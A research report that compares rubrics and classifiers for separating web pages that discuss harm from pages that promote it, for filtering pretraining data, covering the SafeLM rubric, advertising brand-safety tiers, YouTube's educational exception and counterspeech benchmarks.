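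The same problem affects the best-known success. In the 1980s, suicide-prevention experts in Vienna persuaded newspapers to change how they reported suicides on the railway. Sorensen and colleagues credit the campaign with an 84% reduction in suicides, presumably those on the railway. But newspapers also published fewer stories, so the result cannot separate the effect of careful reporting from that of reduced coverage. This distinction matters a great deal for scoring documents, because publishing fewer stories corresponds to removing the subject.

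Stories about people who came through a crisis may help readers, a pattern known as the Papageno effect. Elyoseph and colleagues summarise two reviews that pooled earlier studies, both led by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and published in 2020 and 2022. According to their summary, coverage of celebrity suicides appears to increase suicides, mostly by the reported method, while stories of hope and recovery appear to reduce suicidal thoughts among people at risk. Fewer suicidal thoughts in a study need not mean fewer deaths later.

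Of the ten TEMPOS items, the one on detail about the method is probably the strongest candidate for being both reliable and important. The case for penalising sensational adjectives is weaker on both counts.

None of this is evidence about language models. A person in distress may imitate a death after reading one article, and a helpline number may interrupt the crisis, whereas a model learns to predict text from millions of documents and does not experience such crises. Careful framing might still change what a model learns, but only experiments on models can show whether it does.

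### Advertising tiers

Advertisers have applied a framing scale to far more material than any of these researchers have. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019, after a gunman livestreamed an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Companies had already found their advertisements next to material promoting terrorism. GARM's *Brand Safety Floor + Suitability Framework* defined a "floor" of unacceptable content and divided sensitive material that some advertisers would accept into high, medium and low risk.

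Triton Digital's *IAB Brand Safety and Suitability Framework Methodology* contains a current version of these levels, which Triton adapted from a framework by the IAB, an advertising industry body. The company's models use them to classify podcasts. The table shows the levels for drugs and where the invented pages from the start of this report would probably fall.

| Level | Treatment of drugs | Invented page |
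|---|---|---|
| Floor | Promoting or facilitating illegal use, including instructions for obtaining drugs | Forum post, manufacturing note |
| High risk | Glamorising drugs, or describing recreational use gratuitously | A milder forum post |
| Medium risk | Comedy, storytelling, breaking news and opinion | None |
| Low risk | Educational, scientific or journalistic discussion | History, clinic leaflet |

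This is close to what a developer needs, and it covers eleven subjects, from weapons to online piracy. It separates the history and the leaflet from the forum post. But the floor includes both the forum post and the manufacturing note, so it mixes endorsement with operational detail, as does the toxic label used by Mendu and colleagues.

The medium level reflects the needs of advertisers more than any danger in the text. Breaking news about a shooting ranks as riskier than a later feature analysing it, presumably because few companies want to advertise beside the first report. There is little reason to prefer the feature for a pretraining corpus. The obscenity scale depends largely on how often someone swears, which is easy to count but has almost nothing to do with harm.

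Buyers can also use the risk levels to go back to filtering by subject. DPG Media's *Brand Suitability Controls* lets an advertiser exclude low-risk content in a category, which automatically excludes medium-risk content too. The publisher carries nothing riskier than medium, so an advertiser who chooses that setting for drugs avoids the whole subject, including the medical reporting.

Claims about accuracy are hard to interpret. Google has said that its brand-safety models for YouTube copy human raters' judgements at scale with high accuracy, and its *Connect with audiences on safe, relevant content* cites 99% effectiveness against GARM's floor. According to WFA (2024), the share of advertisements appearing beside harmful or illegal content fell from 6.1% in 2020 to 1.7% in 2023. With so few bad placements, a system that approved everything would be right about 98% of the time. The 99% figure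 for the floor also does not measure whether the system can distinguish education from glamorisation higher up the scale.

The federation closed GARM in August 2024, saying that allegations about its purpose had drained its resources. Elon Musk's company X had sued that year, alleging that advertisers used GARM to organise an illegal boycott. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law covers, as Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026) reports. X and the federation settled in July, and the federation promised not to restart GARM or anything similar (WFA, 2026). In August, X was still trying to revive its claims against ten advertisers, with support from the US Department of Justice, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026).

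In April, the US competition regulator, the FTC (2026), brought a separate case accusing three large advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of colluding to impose common brand-safety standards, including a shared floor aimed at "misinformation". The three settled without admitting wrongdoing, the news agency UPI reported. These disputes suggest caution about categories such as misinformation or "debated social issues", where a rater has to decide which side of an argument is reasonable. They do not discredit separating education from promotion, because they concerned competitors acting together and the effect on political speech.

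### YouTube's exception

Under YouTube's published procedure, reviewers first decide whether a video breaks a rule. If it does, they consider whether it has enough educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context to stay up. A labeller could follow the same order, first marking the dangerous passage and then looking for anything that justifies it.

Context usually counts if it gives basic facts about what the video shows, includes criticism or an opposing view, or discourages viewers from copying what they see. One of these may be enough, so a factual account of a robbery does not also have to condemn the robber. A "don't try this at home" warning may not be enough unless the video explains the possible harm.

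Where the context appears also matters. For hate speech, suicide, graphic violence and some other subjects, it has to be in the picture or sound, because a viewer may see the video embedded on another site without its title or description. Scraped text can also lose its context. A sidebar warning may disappear when software extracts the main text, and a disclaimer at the top of a long page does not help if the developer later splits the page. A labeller should therefore read the same text that the model will receive.

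YouTube may make no exception for some material, including instructions for suicide, for building bombs meant to injure people and for manufacturing firearms. Its rules thus separate operational detail from endorsement more clearly than the advertising tiers do.

YouTube's exception has changed over time. Google's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* (2020) publicly explained the reasoning behind it, and YouTube said then that a news broadcast would not qualify automatically. At that time, a video denying that COVID-19 existed could stay up only if its images or audio refuted the claim or gave more weight to the medical consensus. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025), written for a project that tracks companies' terms, records that in December 2025 YouTube added public-interest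 material such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches. The current page also mentions comments at a public hearing that dispute official health guidance. Reviewers' labels from the two versions might not be comparable, so anyone who reuses moderation decisions as training data needs to know when they were made.

YouTube's pages give examples but no figures on how often two reviewers reach the same decision. The exception is a useful source of criteria, but the pages offer no evidence that people can apply them consistently.

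### Which items suit a web page

Items transfer best when a rater can answer them by marking a passage: whether the page describes a method, quotes a suicide note, names a source of help or explains why an act is dangerous. Asking the rater to copy out the passage would also let someone else check the answer.

Most items about placement and images can't be scored from scraped text, which rarely preserves either. The text also lacks the publisher's reputation and the reader's state of mind, and guessing them from the style would favour polished writing over a drug service's blunt advice.

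Some items need outside knowledge even when the text is complete. A rater cannot recognise a myth about suicide without knowing the facts, or tell whether a tribute has left out a person's struggles without knowing about that person's life. A strong model may know more of these facts than a student rater, but it should still be allowed to answer "cannot tell", much as TEMPOS allows "not applicable".

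Endorsement is too important to drop, despite the poor agreement on glamorisation. It may be possible to split it into smaller questions, such as whether the writer recommends the act, promises that the reader will enjoy it or mocks people who warn against it. Raters can point to a passage that shows each of these. A page that does none of them but still makes the act seem attractive would still require judgement, and should probably get a low-confidence label instead of a confident zero.

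## How does the main published rubric for safety pretraining score framing?

Maini and colleagues published the full prompt behind SafeLM's safety scores. A language model takes the prompt and a web page and returns a whole number from 0 (safest) to 5 (least safe), with a reason of a few words. The team hoped its scoring would become a standard for cleaning pretraining text, and it offers a small classifier that anyone can download from the project page. Framing is a small part of how the prompt defines the six levels.

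### The six levels

| Score | Subject and severity | Language | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No adult themes, violence or references to illegal activity | Respectful, no swearing | – |
| 1 | Alcohol, mild romance, casual mentions of stressful topics | Mild swearing, slang | – |
| 2 | Brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversy | Minor insults, sarcasm | Mild financial, legal or medical advice without a disclaimer or professional endorsement |
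| 3 | Moderate violence, sexual themes, brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | Stereotypes, insults to social groups | Prejudice without aggressive intent |
| 4 | Extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed references to illegal activity, detailed advice that could lead to harm | Strong swearing, slurs | Encouraging self-harm, violence or other dangerous acts |
| 5 | Graphic sexual content involving illegal activity, private information disclosed without consent | Hate speech, violent threats | Promoting illegal or harmful acts, giving instructions for them, or calling for action against people |

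Most of the rubric concerns a page's topic, the strength of its language and the severity of its material. A page cannot score 0 if it contains any violence or refers to illegal activity, which excludes much historical writing and nearly all crime reporting. A brief mention of a crime belongs at level 3 and a detailed one at level 4, so explaining a crime more fully worsens the score, even if the added detail is about the trial and would not help anyone commit the crime.

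Under the prompt, the labeller starts from 0 and assigns the highest level that applies. This avoids the problem of equal weighting in TEMPOS, but it also means that nothing on a page can lower its score. Once one sentence has reached level 4, a warning, a rebuttal or a historian's commentary has no effect. The prompt uses the word "educational" only to describe places where people might use the text, and no level gives credit for an educational or historical purpose.

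Framing matters most at levels 4 and 5, where encouragement and promotion count against a page. Level 5 also covers instructions, so it combines endorsement with operational detail, as GARM's floor does. The test at level 2 is weaker, because a bad medical page can pass it by adding a line telling readers to see a doctor.

The labeller must also understand the "content, context, and tone" of the text, but the prompt does not explain how context or tone should change the score. Its one worked example is a person's statement that "we" should overthrow a corrupt government. The example gets a 4 for extremist beliefs and for advocating an illegal act, though the rubric puts promoting illegal acts at level 5. The prompt has no example of a journalist quoting such a statement, so a labeller has to guess whether a quotation should get the same score as the original statement.

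Applied literally, the rubric does poorly on the four drug pages from the start of this report. The manufacturing note gets a 5, as it should. The forum post gets a 4 for encouraging a dangerous act, or a 5 for promoting an illegal one. But the history of the epidemic could also get a 4 if it describes illegal sales in any detail, and the clinic's leaflet would probably get a 3 or a 4 because its readers use an illegal drug.

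### A museum caption and a court report

One page that Maini and colleagues use to illustrate rewriting is a short, museum-style caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It states that two of the Black victims are still hanging and the third is on the ground, and that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The paper does not give the page's score. The rubric rules out a 0 because the caption describes violence. Level 3 seems the best fit because the caption mentions a crime only briefly, although a stricter labeller might call a description of bodies a detailed reference and choose 4.

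A collector's website might describe the same postcard as a charming piece of local history and suggest that the victims probably deserved it. If the writer used no slurs and made no threats, a labeller could reasonably call this a prejudiced remark without aggressive intent, which is also level 3. The caption that excuses the murder would then get the same score as the one that records it.

The rubric has the same problem with the team's own rewritten text. In the rewritten version, a parent explains to a child that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and often connected to racism. The new text still refers to violence and crime, so a labeller who applied the rubric literally would have to keep it at about level 3, even though the team rewrote the page to make it safe to learn from.

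A neutral news report also scores badly. An invented example is a report that a court has jailed a man for six years for robbing a post office with a shotgun, and that nobody was hurt. It gets a 3 because it mentions a weapon and a crime without much detail. Adding two paragraphs of evidence from the trial could move it to 4, the level for a page that encourages readers to do something dangerous. IPSO's test, which is whether readers need a detail to understand the events, would treat these pages very differently.

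Maini and colleagues compared the scores with another measure of harm. They compiled lists of harmful phrases in 14 categories, counted the phrases in groups of pages, and found fewer in groups with lower scores. This is weak evidence that the scores capture framing, because the lists also contain phrases that reporters, critics and helplines use. The lists include "hate speech" and "voter suppression", and the one for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline". A page that followed WHO's advice to tell readers where to find help could therefore raise the count. The team acknowledges that the count should not fall to zero in rewritten text, since explaining a sensitive subject requires naming it.

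### How the pages got their scores

Maini and colleagues used the prompt to have GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial OpenAI model, score a sample of FineWeb pages. They treated these scores as the correct answers and set some aside for testing. They then used two cheaper methods on the rest of the corpus.

Two models scored each page, and the final score was the higher of the two. The first was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which received the same prompt. The second was a classifier built on gte-base, an embedding model with only 137 million parameters that turns a passage into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

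The embedding classifier accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words of English. For testing, the team split longer pages into chunks and kept the highest chunk score. This can separate a description of an atrocity from the passage that condemns it, and longer documents are more likely to contain a chunk that the classifier scores incorrectly.

The training data may have made framing harder to learn. According to the paper's appendix, the team trained embedding classifiers on 30,000 FineWeb pages, most of them safe, plus 3,000 examples each from 4chan, Jigsaw (a collection of toxic comments) and ToxiGen (a dataset of machine-written hate speech). The released dataset, Locus Lab's *safety_data*, has files for the same four sources. Many of these examples show what a racist post looks like. A classifier could do well on this mixture by learning that certain words are dangerous,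 unless the FineWeb sample happened to include many articles that quote such posts to criticise them.

### What the recall figures cost

The test compared each method's scores with GPT-4o-mini's on the held-out pages. In the table, F1 is the unweighted average over the six levels. "Recall at 1" is the share of pages GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or higher that the method also scored 1 or higher, and "recall at 3" uses 3 as the threshold.

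| Method | F1 | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | – | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of Qwen and gte-base | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The first two methods did poorly partly because of differences in definition. Meta designed Llama Guard to filter conversations with chatbots, not to flag sarcasm or a passing mention of religion. Recall at 3 is a fairer comparison, but even by that measure Llama Guard missed about three-quarters of the pages.

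Combining the two methods gave the best recall at 1 but a lower F1 than gte-base alone. The combination gives a page a 0 only if both methods do, so it includes the false alarms of each. Maini and colleagues report that of the 2,548 test pages GPT-4o-mini had scored 0, gte-base scored 191 above 0 and Qwen scored 621 above 0. The combination must therefore have scored at least 621 of them above 0, or about 24%. Compared with gte-base alone, it found 81 more of the 453 pages with a reference score above 0, and raised at least 430 more false alarms.

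The separate counts for the combination include 671 such pages, which is possible. But they also show 71 pages with a reference score of 0 at level 4 or 5, while gte-base and Qwen together rated only 29 of those pages that high. Taking the higher of the two scores cannot produce more than 29, so these counts probably come from a different version of one of the classifiers.

Training can also favour recall. Because most pages are safe, the team gave mistakes on unsafe pages more weight when training its embedding classifiers. The weight was 100 for the larger ones, including the gte-large classifier that it released. If a page has probability p₀ of deserving a 0 and probability pₖ of deserving some higher level k, a perfectly trained classifier with this weight chooses 0 only if p₀ is greater than 100 × pₖ for every k. A page with little more than a 1% chance of belonging at level 3 therefore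 doesn't get a 0. A page of cake recipes can easily meet that standard, but a page about lynching, overdose or sexual health hardly can, because its vocabulary overlaps with that of unsafe pages. The team warns that other uses might need better overall accuracy.

### Over-scoring by small models

Maini and colleagues tried several small models on 128 random FineWeb pages before settling on Qwen. The Llama models failed to return correctly formatted answers about a quarter of the time. After the team fixed the format, these models often gave a 4 or a 5 to pages that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0.

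One page was a cheerful article about a first-year computer science student who had built robotic sunglasses that lower a shade in bright sunlight. The writer opened with a joke about the end of the world and called the sun a massive glowing ball that sends out radiation. Llama 3.1 8B gave the article a 4, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". It almost certainly made this mistake because it didn't account for the article's tone.

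A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a page of rainfall and temperature forecasts for a Canadian valley, citing financial advice and harmful activity. The smallest Qwen model gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, citing "illegal activity". Both "financial advice" and "illegal activity" appear in the prompt as sample reasons, so these models may have repeated its wording. The prompt's answer format also puts the score first, so the model writes its reason after the score is already set, and the reason is a poor guide to what produced the score.

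Recall alone would have hidden the problem, because a model that gives high scores freely will catch most of the pages that deserve them, and one that gave every page a 5 would have perfect recall. This is why Llama 3.1 8B has the highest recall at 3 in the table, even above the combination the team adopted.

### Who labelled the pages?

The April 2025 paper describes its labels in several ways. Its abstract mentions 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. The section on scoring describes 10,000 "expert-annotated" examples, but also says that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B did the scoring. A few paragraphs later, it attributes the reference labels to GPT-4o-mini and the working scores to Qwen. The appendix refers to "human-annotated scores" without saying how many people gave them, who they were or which pages they read. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS,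 Maini and colleagues omit the number of examples and the labeller, and describe only a classifier that sorts pages into safe and unsafe.

Most likely, a model produced nearly all the labels and people informally checked some of them. Maini and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with GPT-4o-mini or with one another. If the human scores came from the 128 trial pages, they could not have shown much, because at the rates in the test set, that sample would contain about 19 pages scoring above 0 and only about three at level 4 or 5.

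The missing figure matters because GPT-4o-mini may not have followed the rubric very closely. It gave 85% of the test pages a 0. A strict reader would probably have given fewer 0s, since even a passing reference to beer, religion or an election rules one out. GPT-4o-mini may have made sensible allowances for harmless context that the rubric doesn't mention. If so, the reference labels reflect framing better than the written rules do, but readers can't tell from the rules what the allowances were.

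It would also change what Qwen's errors mean. Of the 621 pages that Qwen raised from 0, it put 601 at level 1 or 2, where the rubric is strictest about trivial things. Some of these scores may be mistakes, but in other cases Qwen may have applied the rubric as written while GPT-4o-mini did not. A rubric most needs to separate reporting from approval at level 3, which covers brief mentions of weapons, self-harm and crime. At that level, Qwen gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on only 8 of 80 pages. Only human labels, made with clear instructions about framing, could show which model was right.

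### The rubric on another kind of data

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), including Maini, used the same rubric in *Follow the Gradient* to filter Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 instruction-following examples. A newer model, Qwen 3 8B, scored every example, and the team removed the worst-scoring 20% before fine-tuning four models on the rest. They then attacked each model by adding specially optimised strings of characters to harmful requests. Filtering barely changed the attack success rate in the three smallest models, where it went from 47.7% to 47.3%, from 38% to 39% and from 48.3% to 46.3%. In the largest model, filtering lowered the rate from 11.7% to 8.7%, but removing examples at random lowered it to 9.7%.

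Much of this removal was probably random rather than a failure of the rubric. When the cutoff fell among examples with equal scores, Reddy and colleagues chose between them at random. Several collections of mathematics, code and table exercises each lost between 15.4% and 15.7% of their examples, as expected if almost all of them scored 0 and the removals were random. If so, only about 5% of Tulu 3 scored above 0, and nearly three-quarters of the removed examples had nothing wrong with them under the rubric. The team also tried other cutoffs on one model. Removing 5% lowered its attack success rate from 38% to 36.3% and removing 10% lowered it to 35%, which are small changes given the variation between training runs. Removing 40% raised it to 43%.

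The filter removed a much larger share of two safety-training collections, 33% of WildJailbreak and 44% of WildGuardMix. Some of these examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. The judge scored both together and assigned the highest applicable level, so the refusal could not offset the request. Reddy and colleagues suggest that heavier filtering began to remove material that supports safety. That cannot be the whole explanation, because their own method, which selects examples by their estimated effect on the model, removed similar shares of both collections and still lowered the attack success rate in all four models.

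## Can classifiers tell a page about harm from a page that promotes it?

SafeLM's rubric gives no credit for criticism or historical purpose, so its scores provide little evidence of how well a classifier could recognise either. Counterspeech, which often repeats a hateful or false claim to reject it, is a more direct test.

Gligorić and colleagues collected pairs of texts in which one made such a claim and the other answered it. The longest phrase shared by each pair averaged more than three words, so a classifier could not separate the two texts by spotting a bad phrase alone. The team asked language models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. They also used these models and several older classifiers to judge whether each text was hate speech or misinformation. The table shows some of the error rates for the second task.

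| Classifier | Replies to hate flagged as hateful | Real hate missed | Replies to misinformation flagged as misinformation | Real misinformation missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% | – | – |
| RoBERTa fake-news classifier | – | – | 97.9% | 5.1% |

The fake-news classifier flagged nearly everything, which suggests that it had learned to detect the subject. GPT-4 did much better, but it misjudged whether a reply was using or only mentioning harmful language more often than whether the reply was harmful. It wrongly classified 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation as using the language. It also flagged 15.8% of these misclassified replies as harmful, compared with 4.5% of those it recognised as mentions. This does not prove that one error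 causes the other, since some replies may be harder to interpret.

Tone also mattered. Replies containing words such as "fake" or "lies" were less likely to be wrongly flagged than replies containing "vaccine", "mRNA" or "please". Health agencies usually correct rumours in the calmer style, so a classifier with this error pattern would be most likely to wrongly flag some of the best pages. Replies with quotation marks also had higher error rates, although the hate-speech test seems to have included only about seven such replies.

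Gligorić and colleagues then wrote a prompt for GPT-4 that defined use and mention, explained that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave examples and told the model to reason step by step. Wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The model also caught slightly less actual hate (77.6% instead of 80.0%) and misinformation (89.6% instead of 92.0%). Examples alone reduced wrongly flagged replies to about 5% on both tasks. The team did not report a test of step-by-step reasoning alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain came from the definition.

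### Newer models on similar tests

HateCheck, a public set of short test statements that includes counterspeech, gives the closest comparison for current models. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on it in September 2026. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful statements caught and the share of harmless ones correctly left unflagged, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%. These scores are high, but they combine counterspeech with many other kinds of statement, so they don't show how often the models still mistake counterspeech for hate.

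Wang and Song also compared statements that were identical except for the group they attacked. One model missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, a gap that the average did not show. Its explanations often described the hate as only an expression of the writer's personal dislike. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. The model therefore interpreted otherwise identical statements differently depending on the group they attacked.

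In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), Yadav and Bhardwaj test classifiers on pairs of sentences they wrote in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in Roman letters. In their main example, one sentence says that a woman was called a slur and the other says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. The best of five simple classifiers labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of such pairs, and a large language model got every pair right. But the answer key labels the first sentence misogynistic, even though its writer may only be reporting an insult. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can recognise condemnation but not that it can recognise neutral reporting, which might even lower its score.

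Five commercial moderation services did badly when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested them in 2024 with more than five million queries. All five wrongly flagged counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, which are insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself. In one sample of 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts.

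Language models still struggle with reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems, and none reliably agreed with the judgements of community members. The paper argues that definitions in a prompt cannot supply the contextual judgement this requires. That is consistent with the prompt's success on counterspeech, because a rebuttal usually contains the evidence that it is one, whereas the meaning of a reclaimed slur often depends on who is speaking. Most framing on a web page should likewise be clear from the text, provided that the classifier reads enough of it.

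### Safe, topical and toxic pages

Mendu and colleagues built their system to classify whole pages. It labels a page safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm, so the same page can be topical in one and toxic in another.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Neutral accounts of extremism, education against hate | Promoting racial hatred, endorsing terrorism, harassment |
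| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories and misinformation | Spreading health disinformation, radicalising readers |
| Sexual content | Clinical information, education about consent | Graphic exploitation, making non-consensual acts seem normal |
| Illegal activities | Debates on drug policy, cybersecurity awareness | Guides to fraud, promotion of illegal online markets |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines | Romanticising suicide, promoting anorexia |

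To find test pages, the team ran a deliberately broad prompt over a million pages from Common Crawl, which left about 50,000 candidates. They selected pages from these to cover every topic, added some unrelated ones and had two specialists label all 491, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.77. They then wrote the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP) for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with examples and instructions to reason before answering. According to the paper, they revised the prompt to improve its performance on the test set, though they also mention a separate development set. If the test pages did influence the wording, the scores are somewhat too high.

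The table gives those scores for the toxic label. It also includes HarmFormer, a much smaller classifier that the team trained on the prompt's labels. HarmFormer's scores measure how well it matches those labels, whereas the prompt's scores measure agreement with people.

| Harm | TTP precision | TTP recall | TTP F1 | HarmFormer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
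| Ideological harm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Toxic overall | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The overall score is better than most of the category scores, probably because a toxic page that the prompt puts in the wrong category still counts as toxic. Sexual content is the easiest category, perhaps because pornography and clinical advice share little vocabulary. By contrast, an article about a racist speech may quote much of the speech. The figures for self-inflicted harm are based on only 12 toxic pages. The prompt apparently found 10 of them and wrongly flagged 7 other pages.

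The prompt worked much worse on other models, as Mendu and colleagues had expected, having tuned it for GPT-4o. Its F1 fell to 0.64 on Google's Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 on the open model Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 on a version of DeepSeek's R1. Most of the loss was in recall, which fell to 55%, 23% and 3% respectively. Recall on the R1 version was so low that the model may also have had trouble with the answer format, as some small models did with SafeLM's rubric.

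Models may also apply their own standard of what is unsafe even when the prompt gives a different one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes one experiment in which researchers changed the definition of safety enough that more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but the models changed only about 5%. A developer who moves a rubric to a new model should therefore test it again against human labels, even if the new model is stronger.

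### Pages that report without approving

Mendu and colleagues attribute the prompt's weak results on hate and violence to what they call reporting pages, which describe a hateful or violent incident, or repeat what somebody said about somebody else, without justifying or promoting it. For example, a local newspaper might cover a man's trial for shouting abuse at worshippers outside a mosque, quoting what he shouted and giving his plea and sentencing date. The reporter, like most court reporters, doesn't condemn the abuse, so the article lacks the strong language that protected some of the replies to misinformation.

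Calling such articles toxic lowers precision. They may also lower recall, because a model told not to label reports toxic may miss propaganda written in the style of news. One snippet that the model labelled topical with the prompt says that a German doctor "published his findings" that microwaves cause changes to DNA which can lead to cancer. The snippet is written as a report, but it repeats the claim without questioning or correcting it. A rule that exempts every claim attributed to someone else would therefore be too lenient, and the labeller also has to consider whether the page gives readers a reason to believe the claim.

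To build HarmFormer, the team used the prompt to label three million pages, selected about 258,000 of them with extra weight on the harmful and topical ones, and trained a 149-million-parameter model to predict the labels. As a result, the model learned the prompt's mistakes, such as labeling some court reports toxic, and most of its false alarms were on reporting pages. The labels in its test set also came from the prompt, so if HarmFormer correctly labeled a report topical where the prompt had labeled it toxic, that counted as an error. Its overall F1 of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that it is more accurate than the prompt.

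A set of 1,680 short texts that OpenAI published for testing moderation systems allows a fairer comparison, because its labels did not come from the prompt. The prompt scored an F1 of 0.80 on this set and HarmFormer scored 0.73, ahead of the best version of Llama Guard (0.70) and Perspective API (0.66). HarmFormer, the smaller model, is therefore somewhat less accurate than the prompt on short texts, but the test doesn't measure how it handles a full news article.

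Doubling the amount of text that HarmFormer could read, from 512 to 1,024 tokens, raised its F1 slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. Long texts are difficult for large language models too. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that they became worse at identifying harmful sentences as texts grew longer and more mixed. Those texts combined unrelated sentences, so the models lacked the surrounding explanation they would have in a real article.

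### From a test set to a whole corpus

A test set needs plenty of toxic pages, or it would say little about recall. But this makes precision look better than it will be on a corpus where toxic pages are rare. If π is the share of pages that are toxic, r is recall and f is the share of other pages wrongly flagged, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

If a classifier finds 80% of toxic pages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, its precision is 94% on a test set where half the pages are toxic, but 40% on a corpus where 4% are. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but the corpus has 24 harmless pages for every toxic one, so a larger share of the pages it flags are false alarms.

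Up to 167 of the 491 pages in the test set used by Mendu and colleagues were toxic. At the reported precision and recall, the prompt would have found about 132 of them and wrongly flagged about 20 other pages. If all 20 were among the 211 topical pages, the prompt wrongly flagged 20 topical pages for every 191 it did not flag. In FineWeb, it labelled 10,600 of every 100,000 pages topical and 3,900 toxic. At the same error rate, about 1,100 of those 3,900 toxic labels would be wrong, and precision would fall from 87% to about 72%, assuming the prompt never flags an ordinary safe page. If it flagged even one in 200 ordinary safe pages, precision would be about 61%.

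The same calculation doesn't work for hate and violence. In the test set, the prompt wrongly flagged about 10 pages in this category, against 59 topical pages. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 700 of every 100,000 FineWeb pages, but it flagged only about 300 in total. The topical pages in the test set must have been harder to classify than typical ones, so these figures don't give the real precision, which could still be poor. If the prompt wrongly flagged one in 25 of FineWeb's pages discussing hate or violence, nearly half of its toxic labels in that category would be mistakes. Checking a few hundred flagged pages by hand would settle the question.

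Stronger models still have this problem. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on real tweets, few of which were hateful, and found that it achieved high recall only with very low precision.

### What a filter would discard

Despite those errors, the prompt's labels are the best available estimate of what would be lost by filtering pages by subject. The table shows the share of FineWeb pages in each category.

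| Harm | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| All pages | 10.6% | 3.9% |

If no page is both topical in one category and toxic in another, removing both groups would discard 10.6% + 3.9% = 14.5% of the corpus, and 73% of the discarded pages (10.6/14.5) would only discuss harm. Some pages probably fall into both groups. In the most extreme case, where every toxic page is also topical in another category, the filter would discard 10.6% of the corpus, and 63% of the discarded pages would still have no toxic label.

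Confusing topical pages with toxic ones matters much more for some subjects than for others. FineWeb has about twelve topical pages on hate and violence for every toxic one, and HarmFormer is also weakest on this subject. For self-inflicted harm, toxic pages outnumber topical ones, but the prompt's precision in that category was only 0.59 on the small test sample, so the 1.6% labelled toxic may include many pages that merely discuss dieting or suicidal thoughts.

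A subject filter also discards more pages worth keeping when the corpus is better. Mendu and colleagues found more news, health and legal pages in C4 and FineWeb than in Common Crawl, which has more shopping sites. Earlier quality filters had already removed much of the junk from C4 and FineWeb, so a larger share of the remaining pages on harmful subjects was worth keeping.

Mendu and colleagues left training a model on the filtered data for future work. They tested six existing models by giving them the openings of 10,376 snippets to complete. When the opening was toxic, the models produced toxic text 76% of the time. This shows that the models readily continue harmful text, but not that removing toxic pages from their training data would have prevented it.

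### Later filters and audits

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The audit used sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. Two student annotators read 500 of these sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged.

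These figures are not error rates for a whole corpus, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The team asked annotators to weigh the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it. The annotators sometimes kept a sentence for reasons that a developer might reject, such as preserving the visibility of sex workers in an escort advertisement. They also saw single sentences, which rarely show whether a page is reporting something or promoting it.

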